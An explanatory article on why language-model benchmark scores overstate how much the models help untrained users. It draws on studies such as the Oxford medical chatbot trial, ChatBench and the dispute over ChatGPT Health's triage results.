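# Why benchmark scores fall when untrained people supply the inputs

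## What a benchmark score measures and who writes the questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to score an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Most benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consist of written questions. A program or a human grader compares the model's answers with a key. Developers and researchers cite the scores as evidence of what a model can do in fields such as medicine, law and programming.

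People with no training in those fields use the same models, but they describe their own problems in their own words rather than entering a prepared question. Research in medicine, law, technical support and tutoring suggests that a model often helps these users less than its benchmark score would predict, and sometimes gives them no measurable benefit.

### How a question comes to be written

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2025) argue that anyone who uses the score to infer something about the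 phenomenon already relies on a theory of what being good at the task involves. For a model that the public will use, part of that theory concerns who asks the questions.

In 43.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, the researchers who built the benchmark wrote at least some of the items by hand. Earlier benchmarks supplied items for 42.6%, human exams and other existing sources for 38.2%, and language models for 31.2%. These shares overlap because most benchmarks mix sources. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

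NCCPA, which certifies physician assistants in the United States, tells question writers in its *Checklist For Writing Multiple-Choice Questions* (2020) to give a realistic clinical picture, but also to "exclude irrelevant information that may mislead the examinee" and to focus the question on one specific point. This is sensible in an exam, where a candidate who knows the medicine should not lose marks over a stray detail. It also means that the writer has done some of the diagnostic work. Such a question is a curated input, which is one written or checked by someone who knows which facts the answer depends on. A user-supplied input is whatever a person types or says when describing their own problem.

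Benchmarks that aim at realism also rely on curated inputs. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had practitioners with an average of 14 years' experience write the tasks for *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work. Each task went through about five human reviews, and one reviewer had to confirm that another member of the occupation could complete it with the context provided. The team also tested prompts averaging 42% of the original length, which left out details such as where to find data in the attached files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5, then a leading model, did worse on these prompts and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. This was a fairly gentle test because the people who shortened the prompts knew what they were removing. An untrained user, someone with no training in the subject or in using the model for it, leaves things out without knowing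 that they matter.

An invented example shows how much this can change. A phone has no mobile data, and an engineer describes the fault:

> Mobile data fails on an Android phone. The data switch is on, calls work, the carrier reports no outage and the account has data left. The owner put in a new carrier's SIM card yesterday, and the access point name is still the old carrier's. Which setting should the owner change?

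The owner of the same phone writes:

> my internet keeps not working, its fine at home, ive restarted it twice and i pay enough for this. do i need a new phone

The owner's message fits at least five causes: a data switch that is off, an outage, a SIM card that the carrier has not activated, an exhausted allowance, and a wrong access point name (the setting that tells a phone how to reach its carrier's data network). The engineer has ruled out four of them and named the fifth, so the model has little left to do except recall that the setting can be edited. The owner does not mention the new SIM card, probably because it did not seem relevant. "Fine at home" is a clue, because the phone uses Wi-Fi there, but the owner does not present it as one. The owner also asks a different question, about buying a phone, which a model could answer reasonably without helping to fix the problem.

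A model could reply by asking whether anything changed yesterday, but a benchmark that allows only one question and one answer gives no credit for that. It also doesn't test whether the owner could then find the right menu.

### Three scores and the differences between them

Describing what happens when a person uses a model requires three scores. The model-alone score is the share of tasks the model gets right when given the curated input directly. The unassisted score is the share people get right without the model, and the assisted score is the share they get right with it. All three have to come from the same tasks and marking scheme, and the assisted and model-alone scores have to come from the same model, or the differences between them mean little.

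Two subtractions follow:

- Interaction gap = model-alone score − assisted score
- Uplift = assisted score − unassisted score

The interaction gap compares people using the model with the model working from an expert's question. Uplift compares people who have the model with people who do not. Readers often confuse the two, perhaps because the assisted score appears in both. Here are two invented trials of the same chatbot:

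| | Model alone | Unassisted | Assisted | Interaction gap | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | 90% | 40% | 60% | 30 points | 20 points |
| Trial B | 90% | 60% | 60% | 30 points | 0 points |

The gap is large in both trials, at 30 points. In trial A, 50% more people got the right answer with the chatbot than without it, while in trial B the chatbot made no net difference. A reader who saw only the gap could not tell whether the chatbot had helped people, and a reader who saw only the zero effect in trial B might wrongly conclude that the chatbot could not answer the questions correctly on its own.

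By definition, the gap plus the uplift equals the model-alone score minus the unassisted score. In trial A, the model alone scores 50 points higher than unaided people, and people using it score 20 points higher than unaided people. In trial B, the model alone scores 30 points higher, but people using it score no higher than unaided people. The gap is negative when people using the model score higher than the model alone, and the uplift is negative when they score lower than they would have without it.

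Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND use it for any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI safety institute reserves it for studies of how bad actors might use a model to do harm. Anthropic's usage similarly focuses on weapons and has no methodological definition, and OpenAI has applied the word to changes between model versions. The paper also objects that "uplift" presupposes an improvement, unlike a neutral term such as "treatment effect". The word doesn't presuppose an improvement if it means only the difference between two scores.

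The unassisted score depends on what the people without the model could use instead. A control group with a search engine will usually score higher than one with nothing, which makes the measured uplift smaller. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that control groups in safety studies often have basic internet access, and that search engines now build AI into their results. Such control groups may therefore be getting some AI help.

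A smaller question about the assisted score is how to count people who have the model available but ignore it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that the main analysis keep everyone in their assigned group, which measures the effect of offering the model. It also recommends a separate estimate for those who used the model, to measure the effect of using it.

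When a study reports only one or two of the three scores, readers have to guess the rest. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore asks developers to publish human-alone, AI-alone and human-AI results together, with confidence intervals, in the documents that accompany a new model. A medical trial from Oxford measured all three on the same cases. Some evaluators replace the human participants with simulated users, which are language models that play the person in need of help. This gives an estimate of the human-AI score.

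### Two meanings of elicitation

Evaluators and ordinary users both try to get good answers out of a model. The literature calls both activities elicitation, but they affect different scores.

For an evaluator, elicitation means drawing out a model's best possible performance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as finding the score that represents the model's full capabilities, given as much prompting, further training or computing time as a motivated bad actor might invest. It also cites work that used tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques to raise performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times.

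An ordinary user's elicitation is their attempt to get what they need in a conversation, usually without knowing any of these techniques. The phone owner above made several elicitation errors, which are omissions, distortions or poor questions by the user that lower the chance of a right answer.

Good elicitation by the evaluator raises the model-alone score. If users get none of the benefit, the interaction gap widens even though they do no worse than before. Careless elicitation lowers the model-alone score and can make the gap look small. Readers therefore need to know the settings behind that score to interpret the gap, but published papers often omit them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited thousands of academic evaluations of language models and found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on.

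They also found that the median paper tested a model that scored 10.45 points below the best one available at the time on an index of general capability. That is somewhat more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The figure depends partly on estimated test dates. Among the 746 papers that stated when their tests were run, the median difference was 3.52 points. Either way, an old model-alone score is a poor guide to what current models can do. It is harder to say whether an old interaction gap still holds, because a better model may or may not raise the assisted score too.

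### Precedents in search and in early language models

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, faced a similar problem more than twenty years before chatbots became common. In their batch evaluations, a program submitted fixed queries to a search engine and counted how many of the returned documents were relevant. Since the 1960s the field had largely assumed that a system with better batch results would also serve real searchers better.

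In *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* (2000), Hersh, Turpin and colleagues tested this assumption. They chose Okapi, a method of weighting search terms that had beaten an older baseline by 81% in average precision on 14 earlier topics. Then 12 librarians and 12 graduate students, all experienced searchers, worked on six new queries, three with each system, and were scored on the share of known answers they found. They found 33% with the baseline and 39% with Okapi. The difference was not statistically significant, and all of it came from one query, about which countries import Cuban sugar.

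The study is weaker evidence than its reputation might suggest. In the batch test on the six new queries, Okapi's advantage was only 17.6%, almost the same as the searchers' relative gain of 18.2%. With 24 people and six queries, an effect of that size would be hard to tell from chance. The results for single queries are better evidence. On a query about declining birth rates, Okapi more than quadrupled the batch precision, but the searchers did no better with it.

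In *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results* (2001), Turpin and Hersh followed with a question-answering task, again with 24 users, and the better system again produced no significant improvement. In a larger 2008 experiment, *The Good and the Bad System*, Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues gave 56 students 56 topics and, for each topic, compared the search engines with the best and worst batch scores. Students saved an average of 3.37 relevant documents with the good system and 2.21 with the bad one, a significant difference, but the good systems' average precision was four times as high. On the 14 topics with the smallest relative advantage, around 30%, the difference in documents saved was no longer significant. The systems in the 2001 study were also about 30% apart, so the two results are compatible. Large improvements in the batch score helped searchers, but small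 ones may not have, or the studies may have been too small to detect the effect.

These experiments compared two systems and tested whether the one with the better batch score also worked better when people used it. None of them measured an interaction gap, because a search engine does not answer the question on its own.

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) brought the issue to language models. It proposed evaluating the whole exchange between user and system, including what users typed and how they felt about it, as well as the final output. In one of its five tasks, 342 crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions from an existing benchmark, half of them with a model's help and half without. The models were three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1, all far weaker than those in common use today.

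Accuracy with assistance ranged from 48% to 69%, depending on the model. People with a model generally did better than either the people or the model alone, so the interaction gap was mostly negative. The exception was US foreign policy, where two of the models scored higher by themselves. Model-alone scores also didn't reliably predict which model would help most. On nutrition questions, the model with the lowest score alone tied for the best results as an assistant. In the crossword task, users rated one model clearly the most helpful, but its users were significantly more accurate on only one of five puzzles. This is a reason to score outcomes directly rather than rely on satisfaction surveys.

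The negative gap arose because participants had the benchmark question and its answer options on screen, so an expert had already described the problem for them. They could copy the question, rephrase it or test one option at a time, and over the session they learned to include the answer options more often. They could also overrule the model when they knew better, which was often worthwhile with GPT-3. People have less scope to improve on a stronger model's score. An assisted score cannot exceed 100%, so people using a model that scores 95% alone can beat it by at most five points but can fall short by as many as 95.

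## A medical trial of chatbots alone and in the hands of the public

The best-known example of such a shortfall is a medical trial led by the University of Oxford. Three language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who used the same models on the same cases named one less than 34.5% of the time, and did worse than people who used a search engine or whatever else they would normally turn to. Bean, Payne and colleagues published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Andrew Bean also led the 2025 review of 445 benchmarks.

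Many people already take medical questions to a chatbot. Bean and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which one in six American adults did so at least once a month. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of models' advice on where to seek care, cites a 2026 poll that found a figure of 32%, though the two polls may have asked different questions. People do not always act on what they read. For *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), Yun and Bickmore surveyed 297 online workers. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for health information, 30 followed the advice and 12 checked it elsewhere. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites.

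### The cases and the scoring

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios based on clinical summaries from NICE, which issues guidance to Britain's National Health Service. They revised each one until all three agreed on the best course of action. The illnesses ranged from a common cold and hay fever to a blood clot in the lung and a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. In the haemorrhage case, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema with friends. Every scenario also included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

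Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between 21 August and 14 October 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They assigned people to four groups at random, balancing each group to resemble the national population. Three groups used chatbots, one based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one on Meta's Llama 3 and one on Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. These participants had to send at least one message per case, with no upper limit. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or the NHS website. Each person worked on up to two cases, and the trial continued until every group had given 600 responses.

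Participants answered two questions about each case. One was which health service the patient needed, with five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner (GP), urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. An answer was correct only if it matched the doctors' choice exactly. If the doctors had chosen the emergency department, choosing an ambulance was therefore scored the same as choosing self-care, although the team also recorded whether wrong answers were too urgent or not urgent enough.

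The other question asked participants to name all the conditions they considered relevant. Four more doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the plausible diagnoses for each case, and their combined list became the answer key. A response counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the list, and wrong suggestions carried no penalty. The scoring program also accepted misspellings.

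The trial collected about 60 responses per case in each group, so it measured performance on its ten cases fairly well, but so few cases are weaker evidence about other illnesses. Bean and colleagues chose common conditions whose symptoms people can describe without technical terms, and they note that results might differ for rare illnesses or unusual symptoms.

### A large gap on conditions and a smaller one on what to do

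| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the three models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |
| Average interaction gap | over 60 points | over 12 points |
| Chatbot users against the control group | significantly worse | no significant difference |

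The interaction gap is about five times as large for identifying conditions as for choosing a course of action, where the gap for Llama 3 was not statistically significant. The gap on the course of action is small mainly because the models did poorly on their own, choosing the wrong service in almost 44% of cases even when given the full scenario. If participants had passed on every fact and followed the advice exactly, they would have avoided only around a quarter of their errors on this question. The course of action also matters more for safety, since it determines whether a seriously ill person goes to hospital.

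The model-alone scores need cautious interpretation, partly because Bean and colleagues added those runs after preregistering the human experiment (publicly recording its design and analysis in advance). They gave each model the complete scenario and asked the two questions in separate prompts, because the models were less likely to keep to the multiple-choice format when asked both together. Participants talked to the chatbots in their own way, and some asked only whether the symptoms might be due to stress. The gap therefore reflects differences in both the questions the models were asked and the facts they received.

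List length also affects the condition scores, because one match is enough and a longer list is more likely to contain one. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, while a model asked for every relevant condition might name many more. This makes the 60-point gap less reliable than the 12-point gap, where everyone had to pick a single option. But list length probably doesn't explain the whole 60-point gap. In the conversations, the chatbots suggested only 2.21 conditions on average, yet they mentioned a relevant one about twice as often as users later named one.

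The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot groups' odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), a difference of roughly 13 percentage points. It was also better at naming the more serious "red flag" conditions. No chatbot group differed significantly from the control group in choosing a course of action, but with 600 responses per group, the trial could easily have missed a true difference of around five percentage points in either direction. About 43% of all responses on the course of action were correct, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

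The trial compared chatbots with the web and the NHS site, so its results do not show how a chatbot would affect someone with no other source of information, who might well benefit. AI summaries in search results were in limited use when the trial ran, so its control group probably had less AI help than a control group would today.

Participants may also have been less motivated than real patients. They received £2.25 each and were not ill, and someone frightened by their own symptoms might type more and read the replies more closely. Low effort would reduce the assisted score and make the gap look larger than it would be for real patients. It is a less convincing explanation for why chatbot users were worse than the control group at identifying conditions, because both groups received the same pay. People would have had to put less effort into chatting than into searching. Dropout does not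 seem to be the cause either, since the 101 people who left after starting the task did so at similar rates in all four groups.

On their research group's website, Bean and colleagues write that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". The trial supports this for naming conditions but not for choosing where to go. The University of Oxford's announcement, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, is closer to the second result, reporting that chatbot users made no better decisions than the others. Participants who had used GPT-4o were significantly more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, even though they had done worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing where to go.

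### What users and chatbots wrote

To find out what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the 1,800 conversations, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked. One participant with the gallstones case left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. With a sample this small, the true share of incomplete first messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 70%.

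The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, the chatbot's first answer was right, but it added wrong suggestions after the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In one conversation, a chatbot gave a user in Britain part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Some users handled such errors well. One participant with the kidney-stone case noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms, corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

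Two people who used GPT-4o for the brain haemorrhage case both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and correctly advised the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding. Bean and colleagues present the replies as inconsistent responses to very similar messages, but this difference between the messages was important.

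The omission was an elicitation error, and an exam question would have included the missing detail. But the omission doesn't excuse the reply, because even the shorter message contained enough to justify urgent care. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which is itself an emergency. The chatbot could also have asked how the headache began.

### Medical exam questions as a guide

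Bean and colleagues also checked whether a benchmark would have predicted their results. They took MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing exam questions, and selected 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten cases. For each model and case, they compared the model's exam score with the score of the people who had used it.

The model's exam score was higher than its users' score in all 30 comparisons for identifying conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing a course of action. More importantly, the exam score poorly predicted which cases users would do badly on. The models mostly reached the usual pass mark of 60%, and in several instances a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching case. The team also tried simulated patients, but these predicted users' results poorly too.

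Noise may partly explain the weak relationship. MedQA had 40 suitable questions each for pneumonia and anaemia but only 6 for tinnitus and 10 for the brain haemorrhage, and a score based on so few questions is imprecise. The exam was also never meant to test whether someone in Britain should see a GP or go to hospital. Three models are too few to establish whether those with better exam scores tend to make better assistants, but the trial does show that users can get very poor results with a model that scores highly.

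### Newer models

All three models were already in use in 2024, and developers have since replaced them with more capable ones. Bean and colleagues describe their findings as a lower bound on performance. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but do not know whether users would benefit or whether the gap would grow. The models alone had almost no room to improve at identifying conditions, so a newer one can narrow that gap only by helping users reach a better answer, for example by asking about symptoms they have not mentioned. A newer model could also do better by itself at identifying the right course of action.

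Evidence on that last point is mixed. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models from 2025 or earlier on 45 written cases, ten times each, with no human users. The models had to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The best, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time. Newer models were no better overall, although reasoning models such as o4-mini improved at recognising cases suitable for self-care. Researchers also disagree about ChatGPT Health, a more recent consumer product. *CARE-Bench* cites a test in which it recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies, while *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of such failures to how the tests are set up.

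Three later studies come closer to the Oxford trial because they involve people, but none repeats its full comparison using a model current in late 2026. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (August 2026) still relied on the Oxford figures as evidence of how patients fare with chatbots. It also tested models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, checking among other things whether they asked key questions before giving advice.

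The closest to a repeat is a Chinese trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which Huazhong University of Science and Technology ran from 27 April to 1 July 2025. It randomly assigned 6,360 adults to use a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models from around the start of 2025, v3 or r1. Each participant read one of 48 short cases, guessed the illness and its urgency without help, then used the assigned tool and answered again. The researchers also tested four models alone and 33 doctors on the same cases. The trial registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

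It improves on Oxford's design by using almost five times as many cases and by having everyone answer first without any tool, so it can measure the benefit over no help as well as over a search engine. But it excludes chatbot users who finished in under six minutes and search users only if they finished in under three, and it drops people who answered "don't know". Removing participants after random assignment, under different rules for each group, could make the groups less comparable. The stricter time limit may favour the chatbot group by filtering out more of its careless participants.

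### People with symptoms of their own

The Oxford participants were role-playing, and it is hard to say whether this made the task easier or harder than it is for real patients. They worked from a written account that contained all the necessary facts, whereas a real patient has to notice the symptoms and put them into words. But a real patient can answer follow-up questions that the account doesn't cover, and has a stronger reason to get the answer right.

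*More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 patients for four weeks through diaries and interviews. The patients used language models to weigh up decisions about care, but also to prepare for conversations with doctors, make sense of medical terms and find emotional support. The Oxford trial does not cover most of these uses, and a chatbot could help with them even if it does not help people identify an illness.

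Two studies involving Google tested models on people with real symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) recruited users of the Fitbit health app in the United States between June 2025 and April 2026. They randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini models. One was a plain version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that let the user lead the conversation. Two asked the questions medical students learn for taking a patient's history, such as when the symptom began, where it is and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions.

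All four chatbots that interviewed the user were significantly more accurate than the plain one, by 27.57% on average. An answer counted as accurate if its top five suggestions included the diagnosis from the person's healthcare provider. Chatbots that used the standard medical questions were right in 77.5% of cases and those that chose their own in 72.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Telling a model to keep asking questions may therefore matter more than telling it which questions to ask. This fits the Oxford transcripts, where users often left out symptoms and did not always add them later.

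Breda and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy in the Oxford trial largely to incomplete or distorted information from users. That is only part of the explanation, because participants also failed to use many of the correct suggestions they received. *SymptomAI* cannot show whether interviewing users reduces this failure to use correct suggestions, because it scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses and did not test what users concluded from it. It also had no group without AI and no expert-written version of each case, so it measures neither uplift nor the interaction gap.

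The diagnoses are another weak point because only 1,228 participants reported one, fewer than 9% of those who completed a conversation, and some had seen a doctor before they talked to the chatbot. These participants may have described their symptoms with the diagnosis in mind. The chatbots also did better than doctors who read the same transcripts, but those doctors could not ask questions.

The other study took place at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a medical chatbot that Google built on its Gemini 2.5 models. Patients talked to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. It asked about their symptoms, gave them a summary to check and correct, and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A physician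 watched every conversation over a video link and spoke to the patient afterwards.

Of 100 patients who completed a conversation, 98 attended their appointment and were included in the analysis. AMIE listed the eventual diagnosis in 90% of these cases, placed it among its top three suggestions in 75%, and ranked it first in 56%. Other doctors, who rated the diagnoses without knowing who had made them, found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's and those of the clinic's doctors and nurse practitioners. However, they judged the clinic's treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective. None of the supervising physicians had to stop a conversation.

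These results with real patients are encouraging, but the accuracy figures may be somewhat too high. Brodeur and colleagues took the correct diagnosis from patients' medical records eight weeks after the visit. In 52 of the 98 cases no test had confirmed it, so the diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement. The clinicians had received AMIE's suggestions before the appointment, and many had read them. If the suggestions influenced a diagnosis, AMIE was scored partly against its own output. Accuracy tended to be higher in the cases without a confirming test, which could reflect this influence, or those cases may simply have been easier.

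The study appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026, according to Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, a doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because the mention of a possible cancer had made the patient anxious. The researchers concluded that the evidence does not yet support using such a system on its own. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, similarly said the study cannot show how safe or effective AMIE would be without a supervising doctor, because a doctor supervised every conversation.

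The Boston study also had no control group, and it did not test the decision that the Oxford models had handled badly, which was whether to stay at home, see a doctor or go to hospital. Clinic staff had already established that the patients did not need emergency care, and every patient had an appointment.

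## How much of the gap comes from the form of the test

The models in the Oxford trial took a different form of test when they worked alone than when they worked with users, so part of the gap could come from the form of the test rather than the users. That form includes whether the model has to reply with a single letter, whether it may ask questions, and how researchers score a written reply. Experiments with exam questions and with medical triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) help separate the effect of the form from the effect of the user.

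### Exam questions in a chat window

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) drew 396 questions on physics, moral judgement and three levels of mathematics from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. In the preregistered study, 650 online workers each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. They earned $5 plus 10 cents per correct answer. With the chatbot, they had to send at least one message per question but could otherwise use it as they liked. About half had to attempt each question alone before the chat opened.

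The team also ran each model alone, 50 times per question and in more than one format. In the letter-only format, which is common on public leaderboards, the model had to reply with A, B, C or D. In the free-text format, it received the question and options without further instructions, and GPT-4o extracted an answer from its reply. Across the ten combinations of model and subject, the letter-only score differed from the assisted score by 21 percentage points on average, and the free-text score by 10. About half of the apparent discrepancy therefore came from how the researchers questioned the model rather than from the users.

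These averages ignore direction, so a model-alone score that is 10 points too low counts the same as one that is 10 points too high. They measure how badly each score predicts the assisted score, not the average interaction gap. The format may also have an unusually large effect here, because three of the five subjects were mathematics and a model that can only reply with a letter cannot write out its working. Both models date from 2024. Many newer ones work through a problem before replying, even when the reply is one letter, so the format would probably lower their scores less.

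The gap that remained with free text differed between the models. In mathematics, people using GPT-4o did better than people working alone but significantly worse than GPT-4o alone, while people using Llama did about as well as Llama alone. Across all subjects, Llama's users beat the model on 44% of questions and did worse on 39%, while GPT-4o's users beat theirs on only 15% and did worse on 57%. Llama made more mistakes, which gave its users more to correct. The two models scored 25 points apart when tested alone with free text, but their users scored only 9 points apart if they went straight to the chat and 5 if they tried the question first. Choosing between the models by benchmark score would therefore have meant greatly overestimating how much the choice mattered to users.

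Results on single questions matched even less well. The correlation between a model's free-text score on a question and its users' score was about 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match. Chang and colleagues calculated that the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if users' answers had followed the same distribution as the model's. The model's score correlated even more weakly with uplift, at about 0.26. Still, among people who tried a question before using the chatbot, it helped to correct 54% of wrong answers, while 10% of right answers became wrong.

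Only 34% of the conversations resembled the benchmark, meaning that the user opened with a near-exact version of the question, the model answered, and the user submitted that answer. A language model classified the conversations, so the figure is approximate, but it is low given that participants had the whole question on screen and could have retyped it. Many asked a related question instead, often leaving out information that the problem required. The remaining 10 points may understate the effect of users in other settings, because nobody in this study had to work out which facts mattered. The team later used the conversations to train a simulated user.

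### What the 51.6% consists of

The form of the test is also central to a dispute about ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported the 51.6% failure rate in emergencies mentioned earlier. They called the error under-triage, meaning the product recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

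The team, from Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as test results. This gave 60 vignettes, or short written cases. They ran each vignette in 16 variants that changed the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters:

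- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
- B: book a doctor's appointment some time in the coming weeks
- C: be seen by a doctor within one or two days
- D: go to hospital as an emergency

The prompt also told the model to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions.

D was the single acceptable answer in only four of the 60 vignettes. These covered two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without test results. Each vignette had 16 variants, giving 64 responses in total. ChatGPT Health answered too low in 33 of them, 28 for asthma and 5 for ketoacidosis, choosing C every time. The variants made little difference to cases with a single right answer, as one of the journal's reviewers pointed out, so the 64 responses provide much less information than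 64 different emergencies would.

After another comment from the same reviewer, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 responses. Across all six illnesses, the under-triage rate is about one in six. Neither this rate nor the rate for the first two illnesses estimates how often the product misses emergencies among its users, because both depend on which illnesses the researchers picked. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) mentioned the good results on textbook cases but reported under-triage in "more than half" of emergencies without explaining that the figure came from two illnesses.

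The reviewer had also suggested letting the chatbot answer freely and then assigning its replies to the four levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues responded that they had tested only one template and had deliberately forced a choice to make the scoring reproducible and less subjective. They added to the paper's limitations that a single letter cannot capture hedged advice. They also argued that complete, well-organised cases are the most favourable conditions for a chatbot, so it was unlikely to do better with real users. After publication, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the product was built for conversations with follow-up questions, not for giving one recommendation in response to one prompt, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026).

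The best-conditions argument is reasonable where users leave facts out and the chatbot never learns them, but it is weaker where the chatbot would have asked questions if the prompt hadn't discouraged them. The answers could have supplied missing facts or settled a borderline case.

### The same cases in four formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, led from Macquarie University in Sydney, reran one variant of each of the 60 vignettes on six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Mount Sinai team's log lists GPT-5 mini as the model behind ChatGPT Health at the time of the original test. All six models are newer than that, though developers have since replaced several of them.

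The Macquarie team kept the clinical facts constant and changed the wording, the form of the answer, or both. A language model rewrote each vignette as a message from a patient. A doctor compared the rewrites with the originals, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or urgency. When a model answered in prose, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 assigned a letter to the answer's main recommendation. Both were among the six models tested, so each also judged its own answers.

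| Wording | Form of the answer | Answers in the acceptable range | Under-triage in the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's message | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's message | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six points across formats, but the emergency rate tripled between the best and worst formats. The emergency figures come from only 24 or 48 responses per format, so a few responses can change them a lot.

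The ketoacidosis vignette without test results shows how the 50% arose. When the models answered in prose, they typically wrote that the symptoms looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. The judges had instructions to ignore conditional advice, so they often scored these answers as C. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D in all 12 runs. Every prose answer that counted as under-triage received a C.

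Other researchers have had the same scoring problem. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a 2026 test of answers to questions about breathing problems, told reviewers to disregard advice that depended on symptoms or findings the patient's question didn't mention. Under that rule, "go now if your ketones are high" would not count when the patient had not measured them. This makes scoring more consistent but discards part of the advice. About 60% of the prose answers in the Macquarie study contained such conditional advice, and 37% asked the patient at least one direct question.

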